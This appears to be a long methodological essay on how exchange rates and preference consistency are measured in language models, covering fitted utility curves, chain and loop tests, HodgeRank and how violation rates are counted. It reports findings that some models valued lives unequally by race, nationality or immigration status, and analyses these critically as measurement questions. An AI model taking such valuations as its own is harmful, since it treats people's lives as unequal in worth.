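The problem isn't visible in a chart with one pivot, because the chart has no third rate to compare. In the example, with kettles as the pivot, a car is worth 7.4 kettles and a bicycle 2.7. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests a car is worth 2.7 bicycles. On the curves, a car is worth 7.4 bicycles, so a model that followed them would choose one car over five bicycles.

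The Substack writer Arctotherium summarises GPT-4o's chart by saying that the model values Nigerian lives at about twenty times American ones. The chart's pivot is Japan, so deriving this figure from it requires dividing Nigeria's rate by that of the United States. The result is reliable if the slopes for all three countries are similar. The slopes may well be similar, since the outcomes differ only in the name of the country, but the paper doesn't list them. There is less reason to expect similar slopes for goods as different as human lives, animals and sums of money.

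### What the curve smooths over

Fitting the random utility model replaces any cycle among the raw choices with a single ranking, and fitting the logarithmic curve then removes reversals between quantities of the same good.

Suppose the first fit gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bicycles utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, and gives a car a utility of 0.4. Four bicycles are then worth less than two, and the majority choice between bicycles and the car would switch three times as the number of bicycles increases. The best-fitting logarithmic curve rises steadily and reaches the car's utility once, at about 2.6 bicycles. Its mean squared error is 0.025, half the limit, so bicycles would stay in the analysis with an unremarkable exchange rate of about 2.6 bicycles to the car.

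Reversals of this kind occur in the fitted utilities. A reader who reran the published code found cases such as $600,000 ranking above $800,000. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that noisy data will produce some swaps between neighbouring amounts, and that the dollar amounts are often in the right order when the model compares every pair. His explanation is reasonable, because the default procedure may never ask the model to choose between those two sums. A swap in the fitted utilities is therefore weak evidence of a real reversal. To check for one, a researcher has to look at the model's direct choices between the two amounts, and at its choices between each amount and the same alternative.

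Some uninformative goods also pass the error limit. If quantity doesn't affect the model's choices, the fitted utilities lie close to a flat line and the error is tiny. But the formula divides by the slope, so a slope near zero makes the rate extremely sensitive to small differences in utility. With a slope of 0.02, a good whose utility is 0.1 above that of a single bicycle would be worth about 148 bicycles.

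### Checks that a fitted rate can fail

The most general test of a fitted utility model is to predict choices that were not used to fit it. For GPT-4o, fitted utilities predicted the majority choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs. In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues also fitted the same model to random answers, and its accuracy was 50.3%. GPT-4o's choices therefore have a lot of structure that a utility function can capture.

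That figure comes from the 500 general outcomes, the same set that gave the low cycle rates, not from the goods in the exchange-rate experiments. It also applies to the utilities from the first fit, before the logarithmic curves replace them. A test of the exchange rates would use the curves to predict held-out choices between quantities of different goods. If accuracy fell sharply from the first fit to the second, the curves would be missing real features of the model's choices. The test should report accuracy on close comparisons separately from accuracy on easy ones.

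Each good also needs its own measure of fit. Dropping goods with a mean squared error above 0.05 partly provides this, but it still allows sizeable errors. At that limit, the typical error in utility is 0.22, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in quantity if the slope is 0.5 and about 3 if the slope is 0.2. Reporting each good's error with its slope would show how precise a rate can be. Listing the dropped goods would also help, because choices about them depart furthest from the assumed curve.

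The sign of the slope is just as important and easy to check. If a model's choices treated extra years of life for some public figure as bad, the slope would be negative. A straight downward line could still fit with almost no error, so the paper's error limit does not by itself rule this out. The formula would also still return a number. With a slope of −0.5 and a single-year utility of 1 for that person, it would equate 0.14 of their years with an outcome whose utility is 2. On a chart, the model would appear to value the person highly, even though its choices favored giving them fewer years.

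The most direct check is to ask the model to choose between two quantities that the curves treat as equal. If one life in Japan equals ten in the United States for GPT-4o, its choices between them should split about evenly when averaged over both orders of the options. It should favour Japan when the alternative is five American lives and the United States when it is twenty. These two extra comparisons are needed because position bias could also produce an even split. If the model nearly always chose to save the ten Americans, the fitted rate would be wrong however well the curves matched the utilities. The paper reports no such test for its exchange rates.

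### Newer models

In October 2025, Arctotherium published exchange rates for newer models, using a similar method to compare categories such as race, sex and immigration status. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, several Chinese models and Grok 4 Fast.

GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but white people at about one twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at about an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. According to the summary in a follow-up on political affiliation (Arctotherium, 2025), most models valued men, white people and US immigration enforcement (ICE) agents less than others, and Grok was the only truly egalitarian model.

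The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why such figures need checks on the raw choices. In the immigration comparison, "undocumented immigrants" ranked as the most valuable category and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, ahead of only ICE agents. The two terms refer to largely the same people, so the rate between them should be close to 1 if the model values lives consistently. The model seems to have responded to the connotations of the words. In the same comparison, the implied value of undocumented immigrants was roughly 7,000 times that of ICE agents. With a shared slope of 0.2, a utility gap of about 1.8 would produce that ratio.

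The exchange rates calculated for Claude Haiku 4.5 equate 100 white lives with 8 Black lives or 5.9 South Asian lives. Fitted utilities always produce equations like this, so it is not evidence that the model's choices pass a chain check.

Comparisons between models also need some caution. Mazeika and colleagues note that their prompts do not specify a common starting situation, so each model may assume its own. They find that this causes little distortion in practice, but acknowledge that it means utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* has since extended the approach to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and versions of Grok and DeepSeek. Its data files list each country's scores separately for each framing of the question, so readers can check whether the order of countries depends on the framing.

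### When the model reasons first

In reply to criticism of the paper, Mazeika said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when the model reasons before answering instead of giving only a letter. He compared the two sets of rates to fast and slow thinking in people and said the results would appear in the paper. The NeurIPS version contains no exchange rates with reasoning, so it does not show how large the change was or which models were involved.

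The reply does not claim that the differences between groups disappear in reasoning models, though some readers have concluded this, and a rate near 1 would not establish it. With a shared slope a, the rate is exp((b_X − b_Y)/a), which moves towards 1 if the gap between the groups, b_X − b_Y, shrinks or if the slope rises. Suppose the gap stays at 0.5 while reasoning makes the model give more weight to the number of lives, raising the slope from 0.2 to 2. The rate would fall from about 12 to 1.3. The model would now save the larger group in most cases, but with equal numbers it would favour the same people as before. Choices between equal numbers would therefore show whether the gap had shrunk or the slope had risen.

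Neither set of results includes the checks needed to settle whether the rates describe consistent choices. Arctotherium cites the original paper for coherence and transitivity, but its tests covered earlier models and a different set of outcomes. Mazeika's reply gives the direction of the change, but no counts of reversals or cycles and no direct tests of the quantities that the curves equate. He also said that repeated runs of the original experiment gave nearly identical rates. This is good evidence that the procedure is reproducible, but the rates would also repeat if the procedure smoothed over the same reversal in every run.

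## Testing directly measured rates around a loop

When exchange rates are calculated from fitted utility curves and the quantities match, the A-to-B and B-to-C rates always combine to give the A-to-C rate, even if the model's choices are inconsistent. Checking whether the rates combine this way is therefore informative only if the researcher measures all three separately, each from its own set of choices.

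### Running the check

Take the car, the bicycles and the kettles again, with switches at ten bicycles and at twenty kettles for one car. The series between bicycles and kettles now starts where the first one ended, with ten bicycles against a rising number of kettles. If the model switches at fifty, then

chain residual = ln 10 + ln(50/10) − ln 20 = ln 50 − ln 20 ≈ 0.92.

The residual is the same as with unit rates, but a rate that changes with quantity can no longer explain it, so any gap beyond measurement error is a real inconsistency. However, the researcher cannot set up the second series until the first is finished. If the model switches at 10.4 bicycles, the researcher can avoid rounding by running the second series at both ten and eleven bicycles and interpolating.

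Each question goes into a new conversation, so the model cannot adjust the third rate to fit the first two. Each good must also be worded the same way in all three series. A "bicycle" in one series and a "new road bicycle" in another are different goods, and the loop would not close even for a consistent chooser.

Every series must first pass the single-switch test. A series that never switches cannot be used in the formula, but the bound it gives can still reveal a contradiction. For example, a model that prefers a car to twenty bicycles, and twenty bicycles to ninety kettles, cannot consistently prefer twenty-five kettles to the car.

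### There and back

The shortest loop has two legs, from A to B and back to A. If ten bicycles are worth fifty kettles, fifty kettles should be worth ten bicycles.

With forced choices, a round trip between two goods adds almost no information. For example, the model splits evenly between ten bicycles and fifty kettles in the first measurement. The return measurement holds the kettles at fifty and raises the number of bicycles, so at ten bicycles the prompt repeats a question the model has already answered. If the wording is unchanged, the round trip can fail only because the answers are noisy or the model switches more than once as the quantity rises. A loop of three goods compares three different pairs, so it can fail even when every series is noiseless and has a single switch.

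A round trip becomes informative when the two directions use different prompts, for instance when the model gives a number or when the chooser already owns one of the goods. The usual case is buying and selling. Tak and colleagues asked models for the highest price they would pay for ordinary consumer goods and the price at which they would sell them. People typically ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. All the tested models did the opposite and gave selling prices below their buying prices. A trader who follows the human pattern misses some deals but does not lose money from it alone. A model that would buy a mug for up to $12 and sell it for $9 could lose $3 on every round trip if it traded at its stated prices.

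### How precise the rates have to be

The residual includes errors from all three legs. Suppose each stake is double the one before, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The model switches between 8 and 16 bicycles for a car and, in a series run at about eleven bicycles, between 4 and 8 kettles per bicycle. These rates imply that the car is worth between 8 × 4 = 32 and 16 × 8 = 128 kettles. A direct switch between 32 and 64 kettles, or between 64 and 128, would be consistent with that range. The check would therefore detect only very large inconsistencies, even if the model's answers were perfectly regular.

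A finer series leaves sampling error, which the researcher can estimate by resampling the trials and recalculating the switch point. For small errors, the standard error of a log rate is roughly the standard error of the rate divided by the rate itself, so a switch point of 10 ± 3 bicycles has a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale. If the three legs are independent and each has a standard error of 0.3, the residual has a standard error of

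√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.52.

The gap between fifty and twenty kettles is not statistically significant, though it looks large. The residual of 0.92 is only 1.8 of these standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.10 to 1.93, includes zero, which would mean perfect agreement. At this precision, only a mismatch of about 2.8-fold or more would be significant. A 1.5-fold mismatch would be significant only if each leg had a standard error of about 0.12, which would take roughly six times as many trials.

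A model can also pass this test because its answers are noisy. Noisier answers widen the confidence interval around the residual, which makes it harder to reject consistency. A non-significant residual is therefore evidence of consistency only if the interval is narrow.

### Flights, apartments and hotels

In August 2026, Ford and colleagues published the most thorough loop test of language models so far, using sums of money instead of quantities of goods. They gave each model a short description of a user's priorities, such as keeping the fare low or having more living space, and had it answer two kinds of question on the user's behalf. In the first, the model stated the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, it saw two offers, each an item with a listed price, and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. An answer of +$40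 means the second offer could cost $40 more before the user stopped preferring it.

Six models each answered 300 questions 15 times, giving 27,000 answers. The questions covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three user descriptions for each. Each prompt contained one question and no earlier answers.

Ford and colleagues assume that an offer's value is the item's dollar value minus its price. Differences in value between offers then add up along a path, which gives two tests.

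The path test, which Ford and colleagues call P1, compares a direct answer with a sum of answers. If offer M is $30 better than offer A, and B is $25 better than M, then B should be $55 better than A in the direct comparison. The item-versus-pair test, P2, compares the direct answer with two stand-alone valuations. If the user would pay $400 for a flight listed at $360 and $420 for one listed at $330, the first is a gain of $40 and the second a gain of $90, so the direct comparison should favour the second by $50. Each residual combines three averages, and its standard error follows the same square-root rule as above. They count a rejection when the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

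They also fit all the answers for each user description at once, choosing a dollar value for each item so that the values match the average answers as closely as possible. No other set of values would leave a smaller typical error (root mean square).

| Model | Path test: rejected | Item-versus-pair test: rejected | Fit error, flights | Fit error, apartments | Fit error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
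| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The rejection rates are shares of 96 path comparisons and 48 item-versus-pair comparisons per model. A perfectly consistent model would fail about 5% of these comparisons by chance. The fit errors are percentages of the average listed price.

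Qwen appears to be the most consistent model on the path test, probably only because its answers are the noisiest. When the apartment-hunter's priority was low rent, Qwen's answers differed from the best-fitting single set of values by $67 on average, compared with $28 for Claude Opus 4.8. The test rejected consistency for Opus but not for Qwen, because Qwen's gap was no larger than the noise in its answers would produce (p = 0.38). Across the nine combinations of domain and user description, the joint test rejected consistency in four for Qwen and in all nine for each of the other models.

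Every model failed the item-versus-pair test more often than the path test, and the disagreements in the item-versus-pair test were generally larger. The models' comparisons therefore agreed better with one another than with their stand-alone valuations. This is a reason not to compute an exchange rate by dividing a model's dollar price for a car by its dollar price for a bicycle, because the result may differ from the rate at which the model would trade cars for bicycles directly.

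### Large errors and few reversals

Most of these failures would not change which offer the model recommends. Ford and colleagues count a reversal when the two estimates favour opposite offers and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The path test produced 7 reversals in 576 comparisons across the six models, 4 of them with Opus. The item-versus-pair test produced 19 in 288.

Twelve of the 19 reversals concerned flights, where the fit errors were small, and only one concerned hotels, where the errors were largest. The hotel offers combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so many of them probably differed so much in value that an error of $100 would seldom change their order. An ordinal test, such as a search for preference cycles, would have missed most of the hotel failures.

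Ford and colleagues caution against reading the hotel figures as a property of hotels, because a fit with more free values can absorb more of the disagreement. For each user description, the fit had only three item values to match 23 average hotel answers, but 19 values to match 38 flight answers.

The wide range of hotel prices also makes it less plausible that a dollar counts the same everywhere. In the car example, the second leg began at the quantity where the first had ended. Here the second step of a path begins at the middle offer's listed price, not at the price that would have made it as good as the first offer. The sum is therefore correct only if an extra dollar matters equally at both prices. A user with a budget of $600 a night would violate this condition without being inconsistent, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out binding budgets and wealth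 effects.

### Longer paths

In a further experiment, Ford and colleagues divided four single-feature changes, two in apartment size and two in flight time, into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal steps. They compared the sum of the answers for the steps with the direct answer for the whole change. For every model, the average gap was larger at 16 steps than at 2, rising from 5.8% to 11.6% of the price for GPT-5.5 and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS 120B. Llama's and Qwen's gaps were slightly smaller at 16 steps than at 8.

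Noise alone would produce some of this growth. If every answer had the same scatter, a comparison involving seventeen averages would be about 2.4 times as noisy as one involving three. GPT-5.5's gap doubled, which fits that explanation, but GPT-OSS's gap more than quadrupled. A small bias in the same direction at each step would add up faster than noise. If a model's answer was at least $20 for any increase in floor area, its answers for sixteen steps would total at least $320, even if its answer for the whole increase was $150. The published gaps are absolute values, which omit the direction of the error, and four paths are too few to establish how the error grows with path length.

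Loops of exchange rates should be short because each extra leg adds noise and another chance for bias. A rate that passes through five intermediate goods is therefore much weaker evidence than one that passes through a single good.

### Separating the consistent part from the loops

The number of loops grows quickly with the number of goods. Ten goods have 45 pairs and 120 triads, and checking the triads one by one gives no overall picture. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method, now known as HodgeRank, that analyzes all the pairs together. One of its examples is a market in which goods trade directly for one another. A single list of prices can account for every exchange rate in such a market if and only if the log rates add up to zero around every loop. If all pairs can trade, checking the triads is enough.

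When no set of values for the goods reproduces all the measured rates, the method finds the set that comes closest. It chooses a log value for each good so that the differences between these values fit the measured log rates by least squares. The fitted log rates are the consistent part of the measurements, and the residuals are the loop part.

For example, if rates do not change with quantity and the measured rates are 10 bicycles per car, 5 kettles per bicycle and 20 kettles per car, the residual is 0.92. The best fit spreads it equally over the three legs, changing each log rate by 0.92/3 ≈ 0.31 and so each rate by a factor of about 1.36.

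| Rate | Measured | Consistent part | Loop part (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles per car | 10 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Kettles per bicycle | 5 | 3.7 | 1.36 |
| Kettles per car | 20 | 27.1 | 1/1.36 |

The rates in the middle column chain exactly, since the unrounded values of 7.4 and 3.7 multiply to about 27.1. The loop from car to bicycles to kettles and back to the car has three factors of 1.36, which multiply to the original mismatch of 2.5. If some rates are more precise than others, the fit can give them more weight, and it then corrects the less precise rates more.

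The consistent rates always look orderly, so they are of little use without the loop part. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the loop part a "certificate of reliability" for the fit. For exchange rates, it is safer to report that size as a typical factor, here 1.36, than as a share of the total variation. The loop part is only 1.7% of the squared log rates, which sounds negligible even though the rates around the loop are off by a factor of 2.5. The share also depends on the units. Counting the kettles in dozens would raise it to 4.4% with the same model choices, but the factor would stay at 1.36.

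With only three goods, a nonzero residual does not show which rate is wrong, because any of the three could be. With more goods, every rate belongs to several triads. If only one rate is wrong, every triad that contains it will have a residual of the same size, and the other triads will have none.

Checking triads can miss an inconsistency when only some of the pairs have been tested. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which every complete triad is consistent but a loop of six items is not. This is possible because the pairs that would divide the loop into triads are missing. The least-squares fit still reveals the inconsistency, since no single list of values can match the rates around the long loop.

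The method also assumes that each good is worth the same per unit at every quantity. If goods have unequal slopes, even consistent choices will produce a loop part, so a large loop part calls for a follow-up test at matched quantities. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same split into a model of pairwise comparisons that estimates the ranking and the loop part together.

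### From purchases to moral values

Ford and colleagues asked models to state dollar amounts for purchases on behalf of someone else. A model that gives inconsistent numbers might still make consistent choices, and the study did not compare the two formats. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used choices between hotel rooms. But they inferred the value of every feature from a single fitted model, so their prices cannot be checked against a second, independent route. They also found that the estimated prices varied widely when the questions were reworded.

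Ratio judgments are also used in a decision method where someone states how many times more important one criterion is than another. These ratios should multiply along a path just as exchange rates do. *CritLens* (2026) reports that when language models filled in tables of these ratios, only 57.3% of the tables met the method's consistency requirement.

Health economists have run chain checks on people's social values using person trade-off questions, which ask how many patients of one kind would be as worth treating as a given number of another. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, asked 44 master's students about every pair of five health states, one of them fatal. None of the 39 students in the analysis gave rates that met even a minimum requirement for chaining, and using states of similar severity did not help.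 The check uses unit rates, so a student who gave less weight to each additional patient could be consistent and still fail. But raising the reference group from 10 patients to 100 made no difference.

*The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle* (2002), a study of how the public prioritises patients of different ages, found that very few individual answers chained. Its results suggested, however, that the average rates would chain once people whose rankings were already intransitive were excluded. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, planned a chaining test for a similar Australian survey. They point out that someone who always favours the same group, whatever the numbers, has no trade-off rate to chain.

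There seems to be no published study that measures a language model's exchange rates between moral or social values independently and then chains them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether five models rank violations of moral principles transitively. A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of 60 sets of scenarios, but four of the five models looked transitive after results were averaged over the sets and both presentation orders. Averaging could also hide failures in a chain check if positive and negative residuals from different wordings cancelled out, so researchers should calculate the residual for each wording before averaging. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates between a model's own payoff, environmental benefits and inequality, but these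 rates chain automatically because they come from one linear utility function.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. Ten models compared people described by two acts each, and the researchers converted the choices into chess-style ratings. The acts came from five moral domains (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and ranged from extreme wrongs to extreme virtues. For each pair of domains, the researchers estimated how much one step of intensity in each domain changed the rating, and they called the ratio of the two effects a moral exchange rate. They did not chain these rates, but readers can do so using the ten published values.

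Some triads fit together well. One step of care is worth 0.64 steps of loyalty, and one step of loyalty is worth 0.86 steps of authority, which predicts that one step of care is worth 0.55 steps of authority. The direct rate is also 0.55. Others fit less well. One step of fairness is worth 0.73 steps of loyalty, and one step of loyalty is worth 0.87 steps of sanctity, which predicts a rate of about 0.64 from fairness to sanctity. The direct rate is 1.07, about 1.7 times the prediction. The mismatches in the other eight triads fall between these two.

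The fairness–loyalty and authority–sanctity rates seem to cause most of the inconsistency. The six triads that include either rate have absolute residuals between 0.21 and 0.52. Of the other four triads, three have absolute residuals below 0.1, and care–fairness–sanctity has one of 0.31. A least-squares fit to all ten rates leaves a typical loop part of about 15%.

These mismatches are weak evidence of inconsistent values. The same four acts represent a domain in every pairing, so a judge that added up the worth of a person's two acts would produce rates that chain exactly. A mismatch could mean that the weight of an act depends on the act beside it, which is a coherent way to judge people. It could also be noise, since each two-act description appeared in only 15 comparisons per model and the published rates have no standard errors. Zhang and colleagues call the rates exploratory and note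 that they depend on which act stands for each level of intensity.

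## How violation rates are calculated and reported

Two researchers can report very different violation rates for the same answers without either making a mistake, because they may count different things, allow for different amounts of noise or leave out different cases.

### What counts as one failure

*JEV versus LLMs* reports several scores for one model, JEV, which compared pieces of text in pairs.

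| What the score counts | Consistent | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Triads without a cycle, out of 82,160 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordered triples that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Cycles as a share of the largest possible number | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| Ordered triples that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity | 80.2% | 19.8% |

The first and third rows describe the same 639 cycles. A set of 80 texts has 82,160 triads, but at most 21,320 of them can be cycles at once, so dividing by the smaller number almost quadruples the failure rate. The last row is much higher because strong transitivity also constrains how clear each choice is.

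Larger units fail more often because a single bad answer can make the whole unit fail. In direct comparisons between versions of the same statement, the small model Ministral 3B picked the better version 90.8% of the time, but Ajayi and colleagues found that it answered all 42 questions correctly for only 12 of the 100 ladders. If the errors had been independent, only about two ladders would have been free of them at that accuracy.

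Pass rates also need to be compared with the rate that random answers would achieve. Wasson and colleagues tested sets of seven moral violations and failed a set if any of its 35 triads contained a cycle. Choosing at random in each of the 21 pairs would avoid a cycle in 75% of triads but in only about 0.24% of sets, because only 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible answer patterns match a ranking. The models' majority choices passed in 60% of sets, which is much further above chance than an 80% pass rate for triads would be.

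That 60% also depends on the criterion. When Wasson and colleagues required the model to choose the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair, 13% of sets passed. When they required only that a mixture of transitive rankings could explain the probabilities, 22% passed. DeepSeek V3.2 passed nine of its twelve sets by majority choice but none at the 0.9 threshold, so each of those nine sets had a consistent ranking but at least one pair in which the preference was weaker than 0.9.

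### How often noise looks like a reversal

Suppose a model chooses the bicycles with a probability of exactly 0.5 at two neighbouring stakes, and the researcher runs 20 independent trials at each. The two counts will be equal with a probability of C(40,20)/2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.125. Otherwise, either count is equally likely to be the higher one, so the share appears to fall in

(1 − 0.125)/2 ≈ 44%

of cases, although the true probability has not changed.

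A real rise can also look like a fall. If the true probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected counts are 10 and 12, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(5 + 4.8) ≈ 3.13. With the usual correction for whole numbers, the probability that the second count is lower is

Φ(−2.5/3.13) ≈ 21%.

Running 100 trials at each stake reduces the rate of apparent falls to about 7%. When the true probabilities are equal, however, more trials raise the rate slightly, to 47%, because exact ties become rarer.

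These errors add up over a series. The table shows how often each of four choosers would pass the strict test, which allows no fall at any step, and how often each would have an upward trend significant at the 5% level. Each chooser faces seven stakes, with 20 trials at each. The first two choosers answer every trial independently, and the last sees each option first in half the trials.

| Chooser | Passes the strict test | Significant upward trend |
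|---|---|---|
| Probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps | 19% | Over 99% |
| Tosses a coin at every stake | 0.2% | About 5% |
| Always rejects the bicycles | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks whichever option comes first | 100% | 0% |

The first chooser responds to the stake as it should but still fails four times out of five, so a consistent but noisy model can get a low strict score. The last two choosers get perfect scores while ignoring the stake, which shows that a model can also score high when it has no exchange rate to measure.

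A statistical criterion avoids most false alarms but misses many real falls. In one additional measure, Ajayi and colleagues count a fall between neighbouring steps only if the 95% confidence intervals for the two shares do not overlap. With 20 trials per step, a fall from 10 choices counts only if the next step has at most one.

Another of their measures is the fraction of resamples of the answers in which the curve never falls. They suggest that a value below 0.5 points to genuine non-monotonicity. But a model whose observed shares rose evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 would score 0.19, so the threshold is too demanding for gradual curves.

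Counting majority choices instead of single answers reduces noise but doesn't remove it. If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.55, a single answer will be B 45% of the time, and the majority of 25 answers will still be B about 31% of the time. A cycle in measured majorities can therefore arise from sampling noise alone when the outcomes are close in value.

### Repeated answers at temperature zero

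The calculations above assume independent trials. Ajayi and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order, but they set the temperature to zero, which makes the model give its highest-scoring answer every time. Wasson and colleagues point out that an identical prompt returns identical values when nothing is sampled. The ten repeats in each order therefore amount to one independent trial, apart from small variations in how a hosted model runs.

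Twenty trials of this kind contain only two distinct answers, one for each order, so the share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that always picks the first option gets exactly 50% at every step, while a model that chose at random would get shares that vary around 50%.

This makes the strict test fairer, since sampling noise cannot explain a fall, but it also makes the trend test too easy to pass. Suppose a model accepts the ladder statement only at the top of the seven steps, and only when that version comes first. The data then show 10 acceptances in 140 trials, all at the top step. If the trials were independent, the chance of all ten landing there would be less than one in a billion. But there are only 14 distinct answers, one for each step and order, and only one is an acceptance. The chance of it landing at the top step is 2 in 14, or 14%.

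Rewording the question would be a better way to replicate a result than repeating it verbatim, because it would show whether the answer depends on incidental details of the prompt.

### Scores of 80% and 10%

The strict and trend scores point in opposite directions for two of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | GLM-4.5 base model |
|---|---|---|
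| Curves that never fall | 80.1% | 10.1% |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 58.0% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting held-out choices | 0.961 | 0.794 |
| The same accuracy with the steps shuffled | 0.757 | 0.592 |

Opus's choice share rarely fell as the ladder statement improved, and 80.1% of its curves passed the strict test. This pass rate does not show that the improvement affected Opus's choices, because a curve can pass without a significant trend. A significant trend appeared in 58.0% of the curves, so at least 80.1 − 58.0 = 22.1% of all curves passed without one. Between 38.1% and 58.0% of the curves never fell and clearly rose.

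The GLM base model's choices usually followed the ladder, as the 87.4% indicates, although that figure depends on how many trials each directly read probability is taken to represent. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, and this figure doesn't measure how far the others fell. At most 10.1% can therefore both never fall and clearly rise, so Opus still does better on the two criteria together.

The last two rows of the table come from a different test. Ajayi and colleagues predicted held-out choices from the step of the ladder and the statement it was compared with, then did the same with the steps shuffled. They measured accuracy as the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen acceptance above a randomly chosen rejection. Using the true steps instead of shuffled ones raised this probability by about 0.20 for both GLM and Opus. By this measure, the ladder carried about as much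 information about GLM's choices as about Opus's, although gains from different starting points are not strictly comparable.

Ajayi and colleagues call the strict test "deliberately unforgiving" and defend it as their main measure. They argue that if a model's preferences follow the ladder, a better version should never do worse than a poorer one against the same statement.

The defence is sound for a model's true choice probabilities and holds reasonably well for answers at temperature zero. For sampled answers, it would mean counting noise as incoherence. It also doesn't address the problem of constant curves, but reporting their share would solve that.

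### Combining the two orders

Researchers can pool the two presentation orders or score each separately. Pooling cancels a constant position bias, but it can hide disagreement between the orders. Wasson and colleagues scored them separately and found that reversing the order changed the majority-choice verdict in 8 of 30 combinations of model and severity level. In 26 of the 30, it changed either the ranking or the violations.

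Gemini 2.5 Flash satisfied the mixture model in none of its twelve separate sets, but did when Wasson and colleagues averaged its choices over both orders and all six severity levels. Averaging pulls conflicting probabilities towards one half, where the mixture model's conditions are easy to meet. Llama 4's choices, however, still formed cycles in 11 of 35 triads after averaging.

The rate at which swapping the order of the options changes the winner also depends on which pairs the researcher includes. JEV's winner changed in 36.6% of the pairs where it gave its chosen option a probability below 0.5, but in almost none of the pairs where that probability was above 0.85. The rate over all 27,367 pairs was 8.8%. Adding more easy pairs would lower this figure without making the model any more consistent.

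### What exclusions do to the rate

Excluding models from an analysis can be justified and still change what the result means. Tak and colleagues had models choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as $11 to $24 soon or about $25 later. A model should choose the later sum more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows, but most models' fitted choices did not follow this pattern. A researcher estimating discount rates could reasonably drop these models, since no single rate describes their choices. The remaining rates would then describe only the minority of models that discount regularly, so citing them as evidence that language models discount regularly would be circular.

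Buchanan and Foster score only triads whose first two choices form a chain. Every cycle meets this condition, so excluding the other triads can raise the violation rate but not lower it. Their standard set of 1,080 prompts covers 180 triads, each with three pairs in two orders. Their risk-averse fine-tuned model produced five cycles in 120 scored triads, a rate of 4.2%. If it faced the same set, the rate across all 180 triads would be 2.8%.

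The continuity test scores a path only if the model ranks its two ends on opposite sides of the reference portfolio. This condition favours the model because it removes most ways to fail. All twelve models scored a perfect 1.000, but this is therefore weak evidence of regular behaviour.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and colleagues could fit a regression only where a model's choices varied, and they calculated switch points only where intensity had a significant effect. Of the 48 series, 34 showed some variation and 23 showed a significant effect, so the significant series are 48% of the total but 68% of those with variation. Fifteen series had a switch point within the range, which is 31% of the total but 65% of the significant series. Five series were coherent, which is 10% of the total but 22% of the significant series. (The abstract gives 10.4% of the total, while the introduction gives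 8.3%, which would be four series.) A chain check limited to series with a usable switch point would start from a similarly favourable selection.

Selecting the test material has a comparable effect. Ajayi and colleagues kept only ladders on which their judge model reliably chose the better version. The tested models' 97.3% accuracy in the same kind of comparison partly reflects this selection, so it does not measure their accuracy on statements in general.

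### Comparisons that share data

Most consistency checks use each answer several times, so one error can produce several failures. Ford and colleagues compared each pair of offers along two different paths and used the same direct answer in both comparisons. If that answer is $40 too high, both residuals shift by $40. Ford and colleagues note that each confidence interval is still valid by itself, but the pooled residuals are not independent.

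The 3,000 curves per model in the ladder study are even less independent, because each ladder contributes 30 of them and a badly worded step can affect all 30. Opus's score of 80.1% would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points if the curves were independent, and 4.0 points if each ladder counted as only one observation. The true uncertainty probably lies between the two, and researchers can estimate it by resampling whole ladders instead of individual curves. A half-point lead, such as Opus's over GLM-4.5 without reasoning, may be due to chance.

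Running many tests makes a false rejection more likely. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, a consistent model would have a 37% chance of failing at least one. For the nine joint tests on each model, Ford and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056. This limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%, even if the tests share data. For their prediction tests, Ajayi and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among the significant results.

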